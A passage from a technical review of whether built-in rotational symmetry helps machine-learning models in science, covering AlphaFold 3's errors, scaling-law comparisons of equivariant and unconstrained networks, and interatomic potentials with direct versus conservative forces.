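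Part of this pattern may come from dividing the symmetry error by the total loss. No network can predict a particular protein well from pure noise, so the total loss there is large and the symmetry error is a small share of it. Shen and colleagues note that an earlier study of Proteína, which did not divide the error by the loss, found the largest symmetry errors halfway through the process. The errors are not largest at pure noise by either measure. Errors in the early steps may well be harmless, as Joshi suggests, but the simpler explanation is that networks learn rotation symmetry quickly and almost completely. The errors could still be larger on a few unusual molecules, even if their average share of the loss is small.

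Other recent models have also given up the guarantee. Proteína dates from 2025, and only the larger of the two versions that Shen and colleagues trained uses triangle attention. SimpleFold also uses standard attention in place of invariant point attention. According to *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, it appears slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. Because SimpleFold drops a second major component of AlphaFold 2, its lower accuracy is not necessarily due to the missing symmetry.

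### Mirror images, overlapping atoms and invented order

AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts structures that cannot be right. The failures that Abramson and colleagues describe seem to have causes other than the missing symmetry.

Many molecules have two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and the wrong form of a drug may not work. AlphaFold 3 receives a reference structure with the correct handedness, or chirality. In the PoseBusters test, it generated 25 candidate structures for each complex, and the ranking divided a candidate's score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong chirality or overlapped the protein. Even so, the rate of chirality errors was 4.4%.

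Rotation symmetry would not prevent these errors, because no rotation turns a left hand into a right hand. A network can be exactly equivariant to rotation and still predict the wrong form in every orientation. AlphaFold 2 learned handedness mainly from its loss function, which compares the positions of atoms as measured from each residue's frame. If an atom is 1 Å in front of the plane through three backbone atoms, its mirror image is 1 Å behind the plane, at the same distances from all three. A loss based only on distances would therefore be the same for both, but one based on positions in the frame can distinguish them. AlphaFold 2 has no equivalent error rate on this test, because it was designed for proteins and did not predict the structures of drugs.

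AlphaFold 3 also sometimes places atoms on top of one another, and in extreme cases entire protein chains overlap. Penalising overlaps in the ranking made them rarer. Almost all the remaining overlaps were in large complexes of proteins and nucleic acids, with more than 2,000 residues and more than 100 nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA). Overlapping atoms still overlap after a rotation, so equivariance does not rule them out either. A more plausible cause is that AlphaFold 3 has neither the penalty for impossible geometry that AlphaFold 2 used in training nor hard limits on how close atoms can be.

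The third problem is that AlphaFold 3 can predict compact, realistic-looking structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws these parts as long, loose ribbons, which are easy to recognise. Abramson and colleagues attribute the false structures to the switch to a generative model, which produces sharp local detail even when the atoms' positions are uncertain. They greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from the extended version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 learned to copy the ribbons. The false structures also usually have very low confidence scores, which gives users some warning.

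Without exact symmetry, the quality of a prediction may also depend on the orientation of the random starting positions, which a user would see as extra variation between runs. Shen and colleagues point out that averaging a trained network's output over rotations can remove this dependence. But an averaged network could still produce a mirror image or overlapping atoms.

### When the ligand makes no difference

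A predicted structure can have the right handedness and no overlapping atoms and still be wrong for the conditions specified. Cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, has an open shape on its own and a closed shape when certain small molecules bind to it. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with and without such a molecule.

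This is closely related to one of AlphaFold 2's strengths. Jumper and colleagues say the network was trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the database of known proteins. It can therefore predict the shape of a protein that folds only around a haem group (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin), even when the haem is not in the input. This is useful when the missing partner is always present in nature, but misleading when a researcher wants to know what happens without the partner, as with cereblon.

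The same problem could affect drug design. If a researcher replaces the residues that hold a drug in place, the drug may no longer bind. A model that has learned the relevant physics should then move the drug or become much less confident, while one that relies on similar complexes in its training data may leave the drug where it was. The PoseBusters score cannot distinguish between these two kinds of model, because the benchmark uses natural binding sites and includes proteins similar to those in the training data. Changing the binding site tests for the difference directly, and a network with exact rotation symmetry would need the same test.

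## Built-in symmetry with more data and compute: three comparisons

AlphaFold 3's success does not show whether built-in rotation symmetry would have made it more accurate. To find out, researchers must train networks with and without the symmetry on the same task, at several sizes, and compare how quickly their errors fall. Two groups have done this, one for colliding objects and one for molecules. A third group compared built-in symmetry with large-scale pre-training on particle collisions.

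### Scaling laws and nominal compute

A network's test loss often falls as a power of the computation that goes into training it:

L(C) = F / C^γ.

This is a scaling law, where C is the amount of computation (compute), F sets the level of the loss, and the exponent γ sets how fast the loss falls as compute increases. If γ is 0.25, using ten times the compute reduces the loss to 56% of its original value, because 10^−0.25 ≈ 0.56, and halving the loss takes 2⁴ = 16 times the compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −γ.

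Built-in symmetry could change the level, F, or the slope, γ. If it halves F and leaves γ at 0.25, an unconstrained network needs 16 times the compute to catch up at any budget. If it raises γ, that multiple grows with the budget. Sutton's argument instead implies that the unconstrained network should have the steeper slope and eventually overtake the network with built-in symmetry.

Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as one addition or one multiplication. For an ordinary transformer with N weights trained on D tokens (pieces of input), the standard estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND. For each token, computing the network's output takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. These are nominal FLOPs, because the formula ignores how efficiently a particular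 chip performs them.

### Colliding rigid bodies

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangles. The network receives the meshes at two time steps and predicts the positions of their corners at the next step. The loss is the mean squared error of these predictions. Rotations, shifts and reflections are exact symmetries of this task, provided that the direction of gravity is rotated or reflected with the scene.

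They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr), which is equivariant to all three kinds of transformation. Some of GATr's features are groups of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions and rotations. Both networks treated the triangles as an unordered set, restricted half of their attention heads to triangles of the same object, and moved each object as a rigid whole. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding one symmetry to a network that already has other knowledge of the problem built in.

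The training budgets ran from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ nominal FLOPs. At each budget, Brehmer and colleagues tried several combinations of network size and training length, and then fitted the best achievable loss:

standard transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The ratio of the standard transformer's loss to the equivariant one's is 7.36 / C^0.032, or about 2.3 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 1.8 at 10¹⁹. If extrapolated, the curves would meet at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, but that is a hundred million times the largest budget tested. The 95% confidence intervals for the exponents (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267) also overlap almost completely, so the results are equally consistent with a constant advantage, which is how Brehmer and colleagues describe them.

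By the same curves, the standard transformer would need about 21 times the FLOPs to match the equivariant one, GATr, at the lowest budget and 9 times at the highest. The advantage in training time may be much smaller. In these experiments, training times for two models with the same nominal FLOPs could differ by up to a factor of ten, and GATr generally used the processors less efficiently because it runs many small operations. A tenfold slowdown would cancel the advantage at the highest budget. Brehmer and colleagues think better software could reduce this penalty, but they did not test that.

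The two networks also need different training plans. According to the fits, when the compute budget grows tenfold, the standard transformer should be about twice as large and train on five times as many tokens, while the equivariant transformer should be nearly five times as large and train on only about twice as many. A comparison at a single size or training length could therefore favour either network.

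In a separate experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. With the most data, each network processed every example once, and the equivariant transformer performed better. Its lead grew as data became scarcer and the networks reused examples. However, the standard transformer matched it on small datasets when trained for thousands of passes on randomly shifted and rotated copies of the examples. This augmentation made no difference in the single-pass case, so it compensated for scarce data without making the standard transformer use compute more efficiently.

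### Forces on the atoms of molecules

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a much larger effect. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. They trained each network for one pass over 34 million examples, which contained about 920 million atoms in total.

The comparison covered four kinds of message-passing network. The unconstrained one receives the vectors between neighbouring atoms as plain numbers and has to learn how rotation affects them. EGNN stores vectors at each atom that rotate with the molecule, and calculates its messages from their lengths. GemNet-OC uses distances, angles and the twist between planes of atoms, so a single message depends on four atoms. eSEN stores features that also rotate with the molecule in a known way, but describe in much finer detail how an atom's surroundings vary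 with direction.

| Network | Compute exponent γ | Loss left after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 72% | 132 times |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 67% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 56% | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 40% | 5.6 times |

These differences in slope soon produce large differences in loss. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. eSEN has the steepest curve, but below about 10¹⁶ FLOPs its fitted loss is higher than GemNet-OC's. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, similarly warns that a network whose error falls faster as data is added may still be less accurate on a small dataset.

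Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical GPUs, and the more structured networks still had steeper slopes when loss was plotted against GPU-hours. Slow operations make a network like eSEN take longer to train, but a steeper slope can make up for this once enough GPU-hours are available. The GPU-hours comparison is stronger evidence for practical use than a lead in nominal FLOPs alone.

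### Rotated copies, penalties and averaging

Adding a symmetry loss might give the same benefit without changing the architecture. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested this on the unconstrained network. For every molecule, the network also processed five randomly rotated copies, and the loss measured how far its predictions were from the correctly rotated answers. Each training step therefore took six times as much compute.

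The symmetry loss slightly improved the exponent for data but left the exponent for compute unchanged. Reaching the same loss took six times as much compute, so at equal compute the loss was about 29% higher (6^0.142 ≈ 1.29). When fresh molecules are available, the network evidently learns more from them than from extra copies of old ones. This result covers only one kind of penalty. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried penalising the change in output under very small rotations, as Hebbar and colleagues did for particle jets, but could not keep training stable.

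They then simulated a data shortage by training on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network followed its scaling law at first, then began to overfit. With random rotations, it kept following the law, with the same exponent of about 0.14 as in single-pass training. eSEN also kept its steeper slope, so its lead continued to grow.

This seems to contradict the result for rigid bodies, where augmentation closed the gap, but the two experiments probably had different limits. On the smallest rigid-body datasets, the networks reused each example thousands of times, so the limit was data. In the molecular experiment, with 340,000 molecules and 100 passes, augmented copies worked as well as fresh data, so the limit was compute. Augmentation may also work better for some symmetries than for others. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026)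 reports that plain transformers with limited augmentation learn shifts, rotations and changes of scale more efficiently than combinations of them.

After training, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh applied test-time augmentation to the unconstrained network, averaging its predictions over rotations of each molecule. This barely reduced the loss, and using more than about 32 rotations brought no further gain. By Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem, the small reduction suggests that the part of the output that broke the symmetry was small. The theorem concerns squared error, and this loss is slightly different, but the reasoning is similar. The network had therefore largely learned the symmetry, and most of its disadvantage against eSEN must have come from something else.

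### Particle physics: symmetry against pre-training

The alternative to built-in symmetry is often a network pre-trained on a very large dataset. Bresó-Pla, Greif and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit or Implicit?*, compared the two approaches on simulated particle collisions. For built-in symmetry they used L-GATr, the Lorentz-equivariant transformer described earlier. The pre-trained network was OmniLearn, which had learned from about 100 million jets and needed only fine-tuning for each task. They also trained OmniLearn's architecture from scratch, to separate the effect of pre-training from that of the design.

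All three tasks were to tell apart two nearly identical sets of events. In the first, the network had to reweight one simulator's events until they matched another's, a step in correcting measurements for detector distortions. L-GATr and OmniLearn did about equally well, and both generally beat the network trained from scratch. L-GATr's results varied so much between training runs that a single repeat could reverse the ranking, and Bresó-Pla and colleagues reported its best runs. They suspect that the amount of training data limited L-GATr, because neither more weights nor longer training improved it.

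L-GATr and OmniLearn also performed equally well, within the uncertainties, in a search for rare signals hidden among 100,000 ordinary events. Both did much better than the network trained from scratch.

On the remaining task, which used simulated electron–proton collisions, L-GATr was consistently slightly worse than OmniLearn, with 54.3% accuracy against 54.7%. OmniLearn's architecture also reached 54.7% without pre-training, so pre-training can't explain most of the difference. Bresó-Pla and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because OmniLearn's architecture processes neighbouring particles separately, which L-GATr does not. Architecture therefore mattered more than explicit symmetry or pre-training on this task, whereas symmetry and pre-training reached the same performance ceiling on the other two.

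Which approach takes less compute depends on whether the user has to do the pre-training. In the benchmark, training L-GATr took 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, while fine-tuning OmniLearn took 5.8 × 10¹⁶, about an eighth as much. But pre-training OmniLearn had taken another 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which brings its total to more than 25 times L-GATr's. A physicist who can download the pre-trained weights avoids that computation, but one whose data require new pre-training would save compute only after about 31 tasks of this size.

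The benchmark also shows that nominal FLOPs can be a poor guide to running time. L-GATr needed about eight times as many operations as OmniLearn to process a jet, yet it took 58 milliseconds and OmniLearn took 191. Bresó-Pla and colleagues attribute this to L-GATr's better-optimised software. For rigid bodies, the equivariant network was generally slower at equal FLOPs, so comparing networks by time instead of FLOPs can either help or hurt the equivariant one.

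### Cases where the advantage faded

Other recent experiments are closer to what Sutton would predict. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, trained an ordinary convolutional network and a version equivariant to quarter turns on nine image datasets, with between 3,300 and 262,000 training images. The equivariant version was 10.3 percentage points more accurate on average. Its lead shrank by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in the number of images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. After both networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, the ordinary one was ahead by 2.8 points.

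Factors other than the amount of data may explain part of this decline. The equivariant network had only a sixth as many weights, and a lack of capacity matters more when there is more to learn. The trend also comes from different datasets instead of growing samples of the same one, so the effect of dataset size is hard to separate from that of the subject. The largest gain, 27.9 points, was on upright photographs of 100 types of aircraft, while the gain was only 1.9 points on PatchCamelyon, the largest dataset and the one with no preferred orientation.

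*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tests AllScAIP, a network for molecules that doesn't enforce rotation symmetry, with and without optional inputs that describe angles and distances. When the network had 85 million weights and was trained on 4 million examples, removing these inputs raised the force error by 10%. With 102 million examples, removing them raised the force error by less than 3% and slightly improved the energy predictions. The network also ran more than three times as fast without them. In a smaller version with 35 million weights, removing the inputs raised the force error by about 9% with either dataset. More data made the inputs nearly unnecessary only when the network was large enough to learn the same information itself.

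This differs from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result for eSEN, where describing directions in finer detail made the slope steeper. But their largest eSEN network had only 3.7 million weights, so the benefit might fade in larger networks. The network can also ignore AllScAIP's inputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about exact symmetry.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer, with no built-in symmetry or limit on which atoms interact, and it soon stopped improving. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) got a similar network to work on molecules from the same collection. They trained it to predict rounded energies and forces first, then the exact values. Its loss followed a predictable scaling law, and a version with a billion weights was competitive with eSEN for the same training compute. The training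 method therefore probably caused the earlier failure, and a poor training method could also flatten an unconstrained network's slope.

### Slope or level

Theory predicts only a small change in slope for molecules. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula, a continuous symmetry makes the error fall faster with more data because it reduces the number of dimensions. The molecules in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's dataset have 27 atoms on average, which gives 81 coordinates. Centring the molecule reduces these to 78, and rotation symmetry removes three more. With a smoothness of s = 6, the exponent for data would rise from 0.133 to 0.138. However, the fitted exponent rose from 0.31 in the unconstrained network to 0.75 in eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that a reduction in dimensions cannot explain such a large change, and they call for a new theory of what symmetry does.

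Symmetry may not be the main cause. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their compute exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The unconstrained network has an exponent of 0.142, and EGNN, which adds the symmetry with fairly simple features, raises it only to 0.173. Most of the improvement comes beyond EGNN, as the networks describe the geometry in more detail. This fits the small effect of averaging over rotations. The experiment is good evidence that detailed geometric features help at these scales, but weaker evidence that enforcing symmetry changes the exponent.

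The four networks also differed in depth and in how far they could draw on neighbouring atoms. The unconstrained network had five layers at every size, from 0.2 million to 79 million weights, because adding layers had made it worse when tested at one million weights. EGNN and eSEN had twelve layers. GemNet-OC had four, but it could draw on atoms up to 10 Å away, compared with 6 Å for the others. Using only five layers may have especially limited the largest unconstrained networks, which would flatten their curve.

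Brehmer and colleagues' two transformers were much more alike, and the symmetry mainly changed the level. Their comparison may give a better estimate of what symmetry alone contributes, but it covers only one task. It also does not isolate symmetry completely, because GATr has geometric operations that make it easy to represent objects moving freely under gravity.

All these experiments are small by the standards of modern AI. Brehmer and colleagues' largest compute budget was 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about a millionth of the compute used for the largest language models of 2024. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's largest unconstrained run used about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the 6ND formula. A trend that is straight over a few orders of magnitude may bend at larger scales, as Hölzl and colleagues' reversal after pre-training suggests.

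### A more decisive experiment

To settle the question, researchers would need two networks that differ only in whether they enforce the symmetry. Both should receive the same geometric inputs and draw on the same surrounding atoms. Group convolution allows this comparison because its layers are ordinary layers with some weights tied together, and untying them removes the constraint. Untying also increases the number of weights, so the comparison should use the best size for each network at each budget, with depth and training settings retuned as the networks grow. GATr does not allow such a direct comparison, because its layers are not a restricted form of a standard transformer's.

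The unconstrained network should also train with augmentation, because hardly anyone would use such a network without it. Researchers should run both networks on equally well-optimised software, report both FLOPs and hours, and repeat the experiment on several tasks. At every size, they should measure how much of the unconstrained network's loss comes from imperfect symmetry, as Shen and colleagues did. If that share is tiny but the gap between the networks is large, the constraint must be helping the network learn the rest of the task.

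Small differences in slope would still be hard to detect. With exponents of 0.268 and 0.236, the ratio between the two losses changes by only about 8% for each tenfold increase in compute. Variation between training runs as large as L-GATr's could easily hide that change, so the experiment would need many repeated runs, a much wider range of budgets, or both.

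## Interatomic potentials: symmetry enforced or learned

The molecular networks that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared are called interatomic potentials. They predict energy and forces from the positions and elements of a group of atoms. Their main use is simulation. In molecular dynamics, a program calculates the forces, moves every atom to where it would be about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) later, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

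Researchers can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, usually with an approximation called density functional theory (DFT), but this is too slow for large systems or long simulations. They therefore train networks to reproduce DFT results with much less computation. These networks are a demanding test of built-in structure, because each prediction determines the positions that the network receives next. A small error that always acts in the same direction can build up over a long simulation, even if it barely affects the test score.

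### Two separate constraints

The first constraint is rotational symmetry. Turning a whole group of atoms must leave the energy V unchanged and turn the forces with the atoms. The second concerns how the forces relate to the energy. In physics, the force on atom j is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to its position rⱼ:

fⱼ = −∂V/∂rⱼ.

The force therefore points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. A network can predict V alone and differentiate it to get the forces. These forces are called conservative because a simulation using them conserves total energy, apart from small errors from the finite time step. A network can also output the force on each atom directly, as three numbers that need not be consistent with the energy. According to Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, predicting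 forces directly makes a network two to three times faster because it skips the differentiation.

A designer can enforce rotational symmetry without energy conservation, or the reverse. Forces that a network predicts directly can rotate correctly with the atoms and still not be the gradient of any energy. If a network instead predicts an energy that changes slightly when the atoms are rotated, the forces computed from its gradient are conservative but do not rotate exactly with the atoms.

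### NequIP and the value of scarce data

NequIP, which Batzner and colleagues published in 2022, enforces both constraints. Each atom has features of several angular orders, and a feature of order λ has 2λ + 1 components. An order-0 feature is a single number that rotation does not change. An order-1 feature is a vector with three components, and an order-2 feature has five components and can describe a stretch along an axis. The symmetry is a hard constraint because the network multiplies features only in ways that give a result of definite order. For example, two vectors can produce a number (their dot product), another vector (their cross product) or an order-2 feature.

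Batzner and colleagues reported that NequIP outperformed existing models with up to a thousand times fewer training examples. This was a strong argument for built-in symmetry when datasets were small and each example required a DFT calculation that took a lot of computing time. Successors such as Allegro and MACE kept the built-in symmetry. Datasets have since grown enormously, and Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that, because of this growth, efficiency with little data should no longer decide the design.

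### Matching the accuracy without enforced rotation

Bigi, Pegolo and their co-authors use the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), a graph network that does not enforce rotational symmetry. A transformer applies attention among the edges that connect each atom to its neighbours. PET learns to handle rotations from randomly rotated copies of the training structures.

Although PET is described as unconstrained, it enforces symmetry under shifts and reorderings of atoms, and learns only rotations and reflections. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies a network would need to learn each symmetry, assuming that the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 Å. Mirror symmetry needs only two. Rotation needs about 20,000, because a neighbour 4 Å away can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 201 Å², and each copy covers a patch of 0.1 by 0.1 Å. Shifts within a cubic cell 10 Å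 wide would need a million, and reorderings of 30 neighbours would need 30!, or about 10³². These estimates are crude, but they give a practical reason to enforce the last two symmetries and learn the others.

Bigi and colleagues compared the largest version, which has 730 million weights, with leading equivariant networks on a benchmark for discovering new materials. In the table, the F1 score measures how well a network identifies stable materials. The other columns give errors in predicted heat conduction and predicted positions of atoms after they settle into a low-energy arrangement.

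| Network | F1 (higher is better) | Heat conduction error | Structure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| eSEN | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| NequIP, recent version | 0.906 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

These results for PET are averages over a grid of rotations. Without averaging, its structure error rises to 0.070, while its heat conduction error stays the same.

On a dataset of drug-like molecules and peptides, a PET network with 190 million weights had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of molecules. It had lower force errors on five, while eSEN did better on water and on amino acids in solution. Bigi and colleagues also found that PET balanced accuracy and speed very well.

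PET needed three times as many passes through this dataset as eSEN. Bigi and colleagues attribute the extra passes to having to learn the symmetry, but each pass takes less computation, and they think the total was about the same. They inferred this from running speeds because eSEN's training times were not available. On a smaller dataset, fine-tuning an already trained PET network took less than a twentieth of the passes needed to train one from scratch and halved the error.

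This seems to conflict with the much steeper scaling that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found for eSEN. But it supports the suspicion that their unconstrained network had a flatter scaling curve partly because the network itself was weak, not only because it lacked built-in symmetry.

The remaining asymmetry can still change a result qualitatively. In titanium's body-centred cubic crystal form, all the forces cancel by symmetry, although the arrangement is unstable at low temperature. An exactly equivariant network therefore leaves the atoms in place, while PET's small asymmetries move them, and the crystal shifts into a more stable form. This helps a researcher who wants the stable form, but it can mislead software that classifies crystals by their symmetry. Across 256,963 materials, PET with conservative forces preserved the starting symmetry in 70% of cases at a tolerance of 0.01 Å, and in 88% at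 0.1 Å. With direct forces, the figures were 16% and 81%.

### How much symmetry the network learns

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured PET's departures from symmetry directly. As Shen and colleagues did, they turn a structure x by a rotation or reflection g, run the network and turn its output back. Their equivariance error is the square root of the variance of the results, so it has the same units as an ordinary prediction error:

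A = √(average over g of ‖ρ(g⁻¹)f(gx) − m‖²),

where m is the average of ρ(g⁻¹)f(gx) over all g.

For each test structure, Domina and colleagues divided the equivariance error (the inconsistency in predictions when the structure is rotated) by the network's total error. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for direct forces and 26% for direct stress (the internal forces per unit area in a crystal).

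The two parts of the error add as squares, so a ratio of 31% means that imperfect symmetry accounts for roughly a tenth of the squared force error (0.31² ≈ 0.10). Removing the asymmetry completely would lower the typical force error by only about 5%. A tenth is still far more than the 0.1% that Shen and colleagues measured in another force network, so how quickly and completely a network learns the symmetry evidently depends on the network and the data.

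Domina and colleagues also sorted the network's internal features by angular order as training progressed. For about the first 20 of 2,000 passes, the outputs consisted mostly of order-0 features, whatever the network was meant to predict. Order-1 features then appeared suddenly in the forces, while the order-2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes.

The late start suggested that PET might fail on quantities of higher order, since its inputs are only distances and vectors. Domina and colleagues tested this by training it to predict the order-8 part of a molecule's electron density. It made no progress in 2,000 passes and eventually predicted values close to zero. Its equivariance error fell at the same time, because rotation leaves zero unchanged. A low equivariance error therefore has little value on its own.

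Domina and colleagues added only the missing bias by replacing the input arrows with spherical harmonics, functions that describe a direction at several angular orders. The network still failed with inputs up to order 2, but it learned the task with inputs up to order 4 or 8. The change added almost no computation and left the network free to break the symmetry. They also refitted PET's last layer alone, with a penalty on asymmetry. This halved the equivariance error of the stress while increasing its prediction error by less than 1%, but it brought little improvement in the other outputs.

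In another experiment, PET closed the gap with more training and no change to its design. It had to predict a number that changes sign in a mirror image, which requires combining at least three arrows. It made no progress for about 120 training passes, then improved rapidly. A researcher who had stopped before then would have concluded that PET could not learn the task.

### Properties with more complicated symmetry

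Abbott, Pegolo and their co-authors applied PET to several properties besides energy and forces, including how a molecule's charge is distributed and responds to an electric field, the shielding that determines its magnetic resonance signals, and its electron density. PET matched or improved on published reference models and took less computation to run. Larger versions had lower prediction and equivariance errors.

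One weakness of enforced symmetry is that multiplying features of high angular order takes a lot of compute. In the simplest method, the compute grows as the sixth power of the highest order, so going from order 2 to order 6 multiplies it by 729. Designers therefore usually stop at a low order and build higher-order features by multiplying lower-order ones together.

This can fail in highly symmetric surroundings. In a perfect gold crystal, each of an atom's neighbours has another directly opposite it, so the arrows to them cancel. The order-2 features also cancel because the crystal's three axes are equivalent, and the lowest-order directional features that remain are of order 4. A network limited to lower orders therefore has no nonzero directional features to multiply.

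Abbott and colleagues tested this on gold crystals with slightly displaced atoms, using quantities up to order 6 that describe each atom's electrons. They fitted each network to one crystal and tested it on 99 others. MACE could fit orders that it had to build from lower ones, but on new crystals it did well only on orders included from the start, and its predictions for the others were often no better than predicting zero. A version of MACE with all the necessary orders also worked on new crystals, even when it was as small as the smallest PET. The test is therefore evidence against cutting off the orders too early. It counts against enforcing symmetry only indirectly, because including higher orders takes more computation.

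All three papers in favour of learned symmetry come from the laboratory in Lausanne that develops PET. They use public benchmarks to compare their models with published competing models, but other groups might tune the competing models better.

### How direct forces add energy

Conservative forces are harder to learn than rotational symmetry because there is no simple way to teach them by adding altered copies of the training data. For a structure with 30 atoms, the derivatives of the 90 force components with respect to the 90 coordinates form a 90 × 90 table. If the forces are the gradient of an energy, this table must be symmetric, so its 8,010 off-diagonal entries must match in pairs. Checking them all during training takes too much computation.

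Even a small non-conservative error in the forces can have a large effect. Suppose an atom circles its resting position at a distance of 0.5 Å, and the direct force includes an error of 5 meV/Å that always pushes it along the circle. Each lap is 3.14 Å long, so the error adds 15.7 meV per lap. At five laps per picosecond (1,000 femtoseconds), the atom gains about 79 meV per picosecond, about three times the typical thermal energy of 26 meV at room temperature. If it circles the other way, it loses energy at the same rate. Conservative forces prevent both, because the atom has the same potential energy each time it returns to its starting point.

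Real errors vary from place to place and partly cancel, but nothing ensures that they cancel completely. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, showed the effect with a simple formula for the energy of a 13-atom cluster. They kept the energy exact but rotated every force by 0.05 radians (about three degrees), and the cluster gained 3.3 eV in 800 femtoseconds.

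Trained networks show the same problem. Hänseroth and Dreßler cite several studies in which simulations with direct-force networks steadily gained or lost total energy. A thermostat, which adds or removes heat to hold the temperature steady, does not correct all the effects. In one benchmark with a thermostat, the atoms as a group drifted about a million times as far with direct forces as with conservative ones.

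In the earlier *The dark side of the forces* (2025), Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti found that networks have difficulty learning to conserve energy and that the failure is hard to monitor. They could still get correct results from direct forces by using them for most steps and periodically correcting them with conservative forces. Bigi, Pegolo and their co-authors also recommend training on direct forces first, which takes little compute, and then fine-tuning with conservative forces.

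Early versions of their own large PET network show why test error is a poor guide. On a benchmark of crystals similar to its training data, the version with direct forces had an average force error of 12.5 meV/Å, compared with 21.3 for the conservative version. But in calculations of how strongly materials resist shearing, the direct-force version had an average error of 23.0 gigapascals, compared with 8.7 for the conservative one. These calculations first let the atoms settle, a step that may not work properly with direct forces.

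### Fourteen tests with known answers

Hänseroth and Dreßler looked for ways to detect such failures without long simulations or new DFT calculations. They wrote fourteen tests, called probes, based on properties that the true energy must have for any material, so the correct answer to each is known in advance.

| Kind of probe | Number | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 5 | Turn a cluster and compare the energies | No change |
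| Consistency | 5 | Compare the forces with the slope of the energy | No difference |
| Thermal equilibrium | 3 | Compare temperatures calculated from forces and from speeds | Ratio of 1 |
| Smoothness | 1 | Stretch a bond and follow the energy | One minimum, no jumps |

Each probe measures a deviation d from the correct result and converts it into a score:

S = exp(−d/λ),

where λ is a sensitivity chosen for that probe. A perfect result scores 1, and a deviation equal to λ scores 0.37. One consistency probe pushes an atom in one direction and measures the change in force in another, then swaps the two directions. For the circling atom, the changes are 0.01 and −0.01 eV/Å per ångström, which differ by 0.02. Since λ is 0.02 for this probe, a network with that difference in every pair tested would score 0.37.

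They ran the probes on 64 trained networks, using small clusters and crystals of ten elements. The overall score, the geometric mean of the probe scores, ranged from 0.95 down to 0.01, although all the networks have low reported errors on ordinary tests. Four of the networks together cover the possible combinations of the two constraints.

| Network | Constraints enforced | Rotation score | Forces match energy | Overall |
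|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 (large) | Both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| eSEN (small, direct) | Rotation only | 0.932 | 0.006 | 0.22 |
| PET-OAM-XL | Conservative forces only | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.11 |
| ORB-v3 (direct) | Neither | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.02 |

ORB-v3 also has a version that shares most of its design but gets the forces by differentiating an energy. It scored 0.823 for matching the energy, compared with 0.208 for direct forces. Its score is below 1 partly because the probe estimates slopes from small steps with limited numerical precision. Differentiating an energy guarantees conservation only if the energy is smooth. Conservative versions of ORB-v3 that limit the number of neighbours can gain or lose energy in simulations, because the energy jumps when a neighbour enters or leaves the list.

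Hänseroth and Dreßler report that rotation scores divide the models cleanly into two groups. MACE, NequIP, Allegro and several other equivariant families scored above 0.98, while PET, ORB and AllScAIP scored close to zero. However, the two versions of EquiformerV2 in their table scored only 0.050 and 0.020, even though the architecture is rotation-equivariant by design. Rounding or approximations in the code may explain these low scores.

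### What a rotation score of zero means

The rotation probe is very strict. It rotates a 13-atom cluster eight times and adds the average change in energy, in meV, to the average discrepancy in force, in meV/Å. The score is exp(−d), where d is this sum. If both averages are 1, the score is 0.14, and if both are 5, it is 0.00005. A table with three decimal places shows zero whether both averages are 5 or 500.

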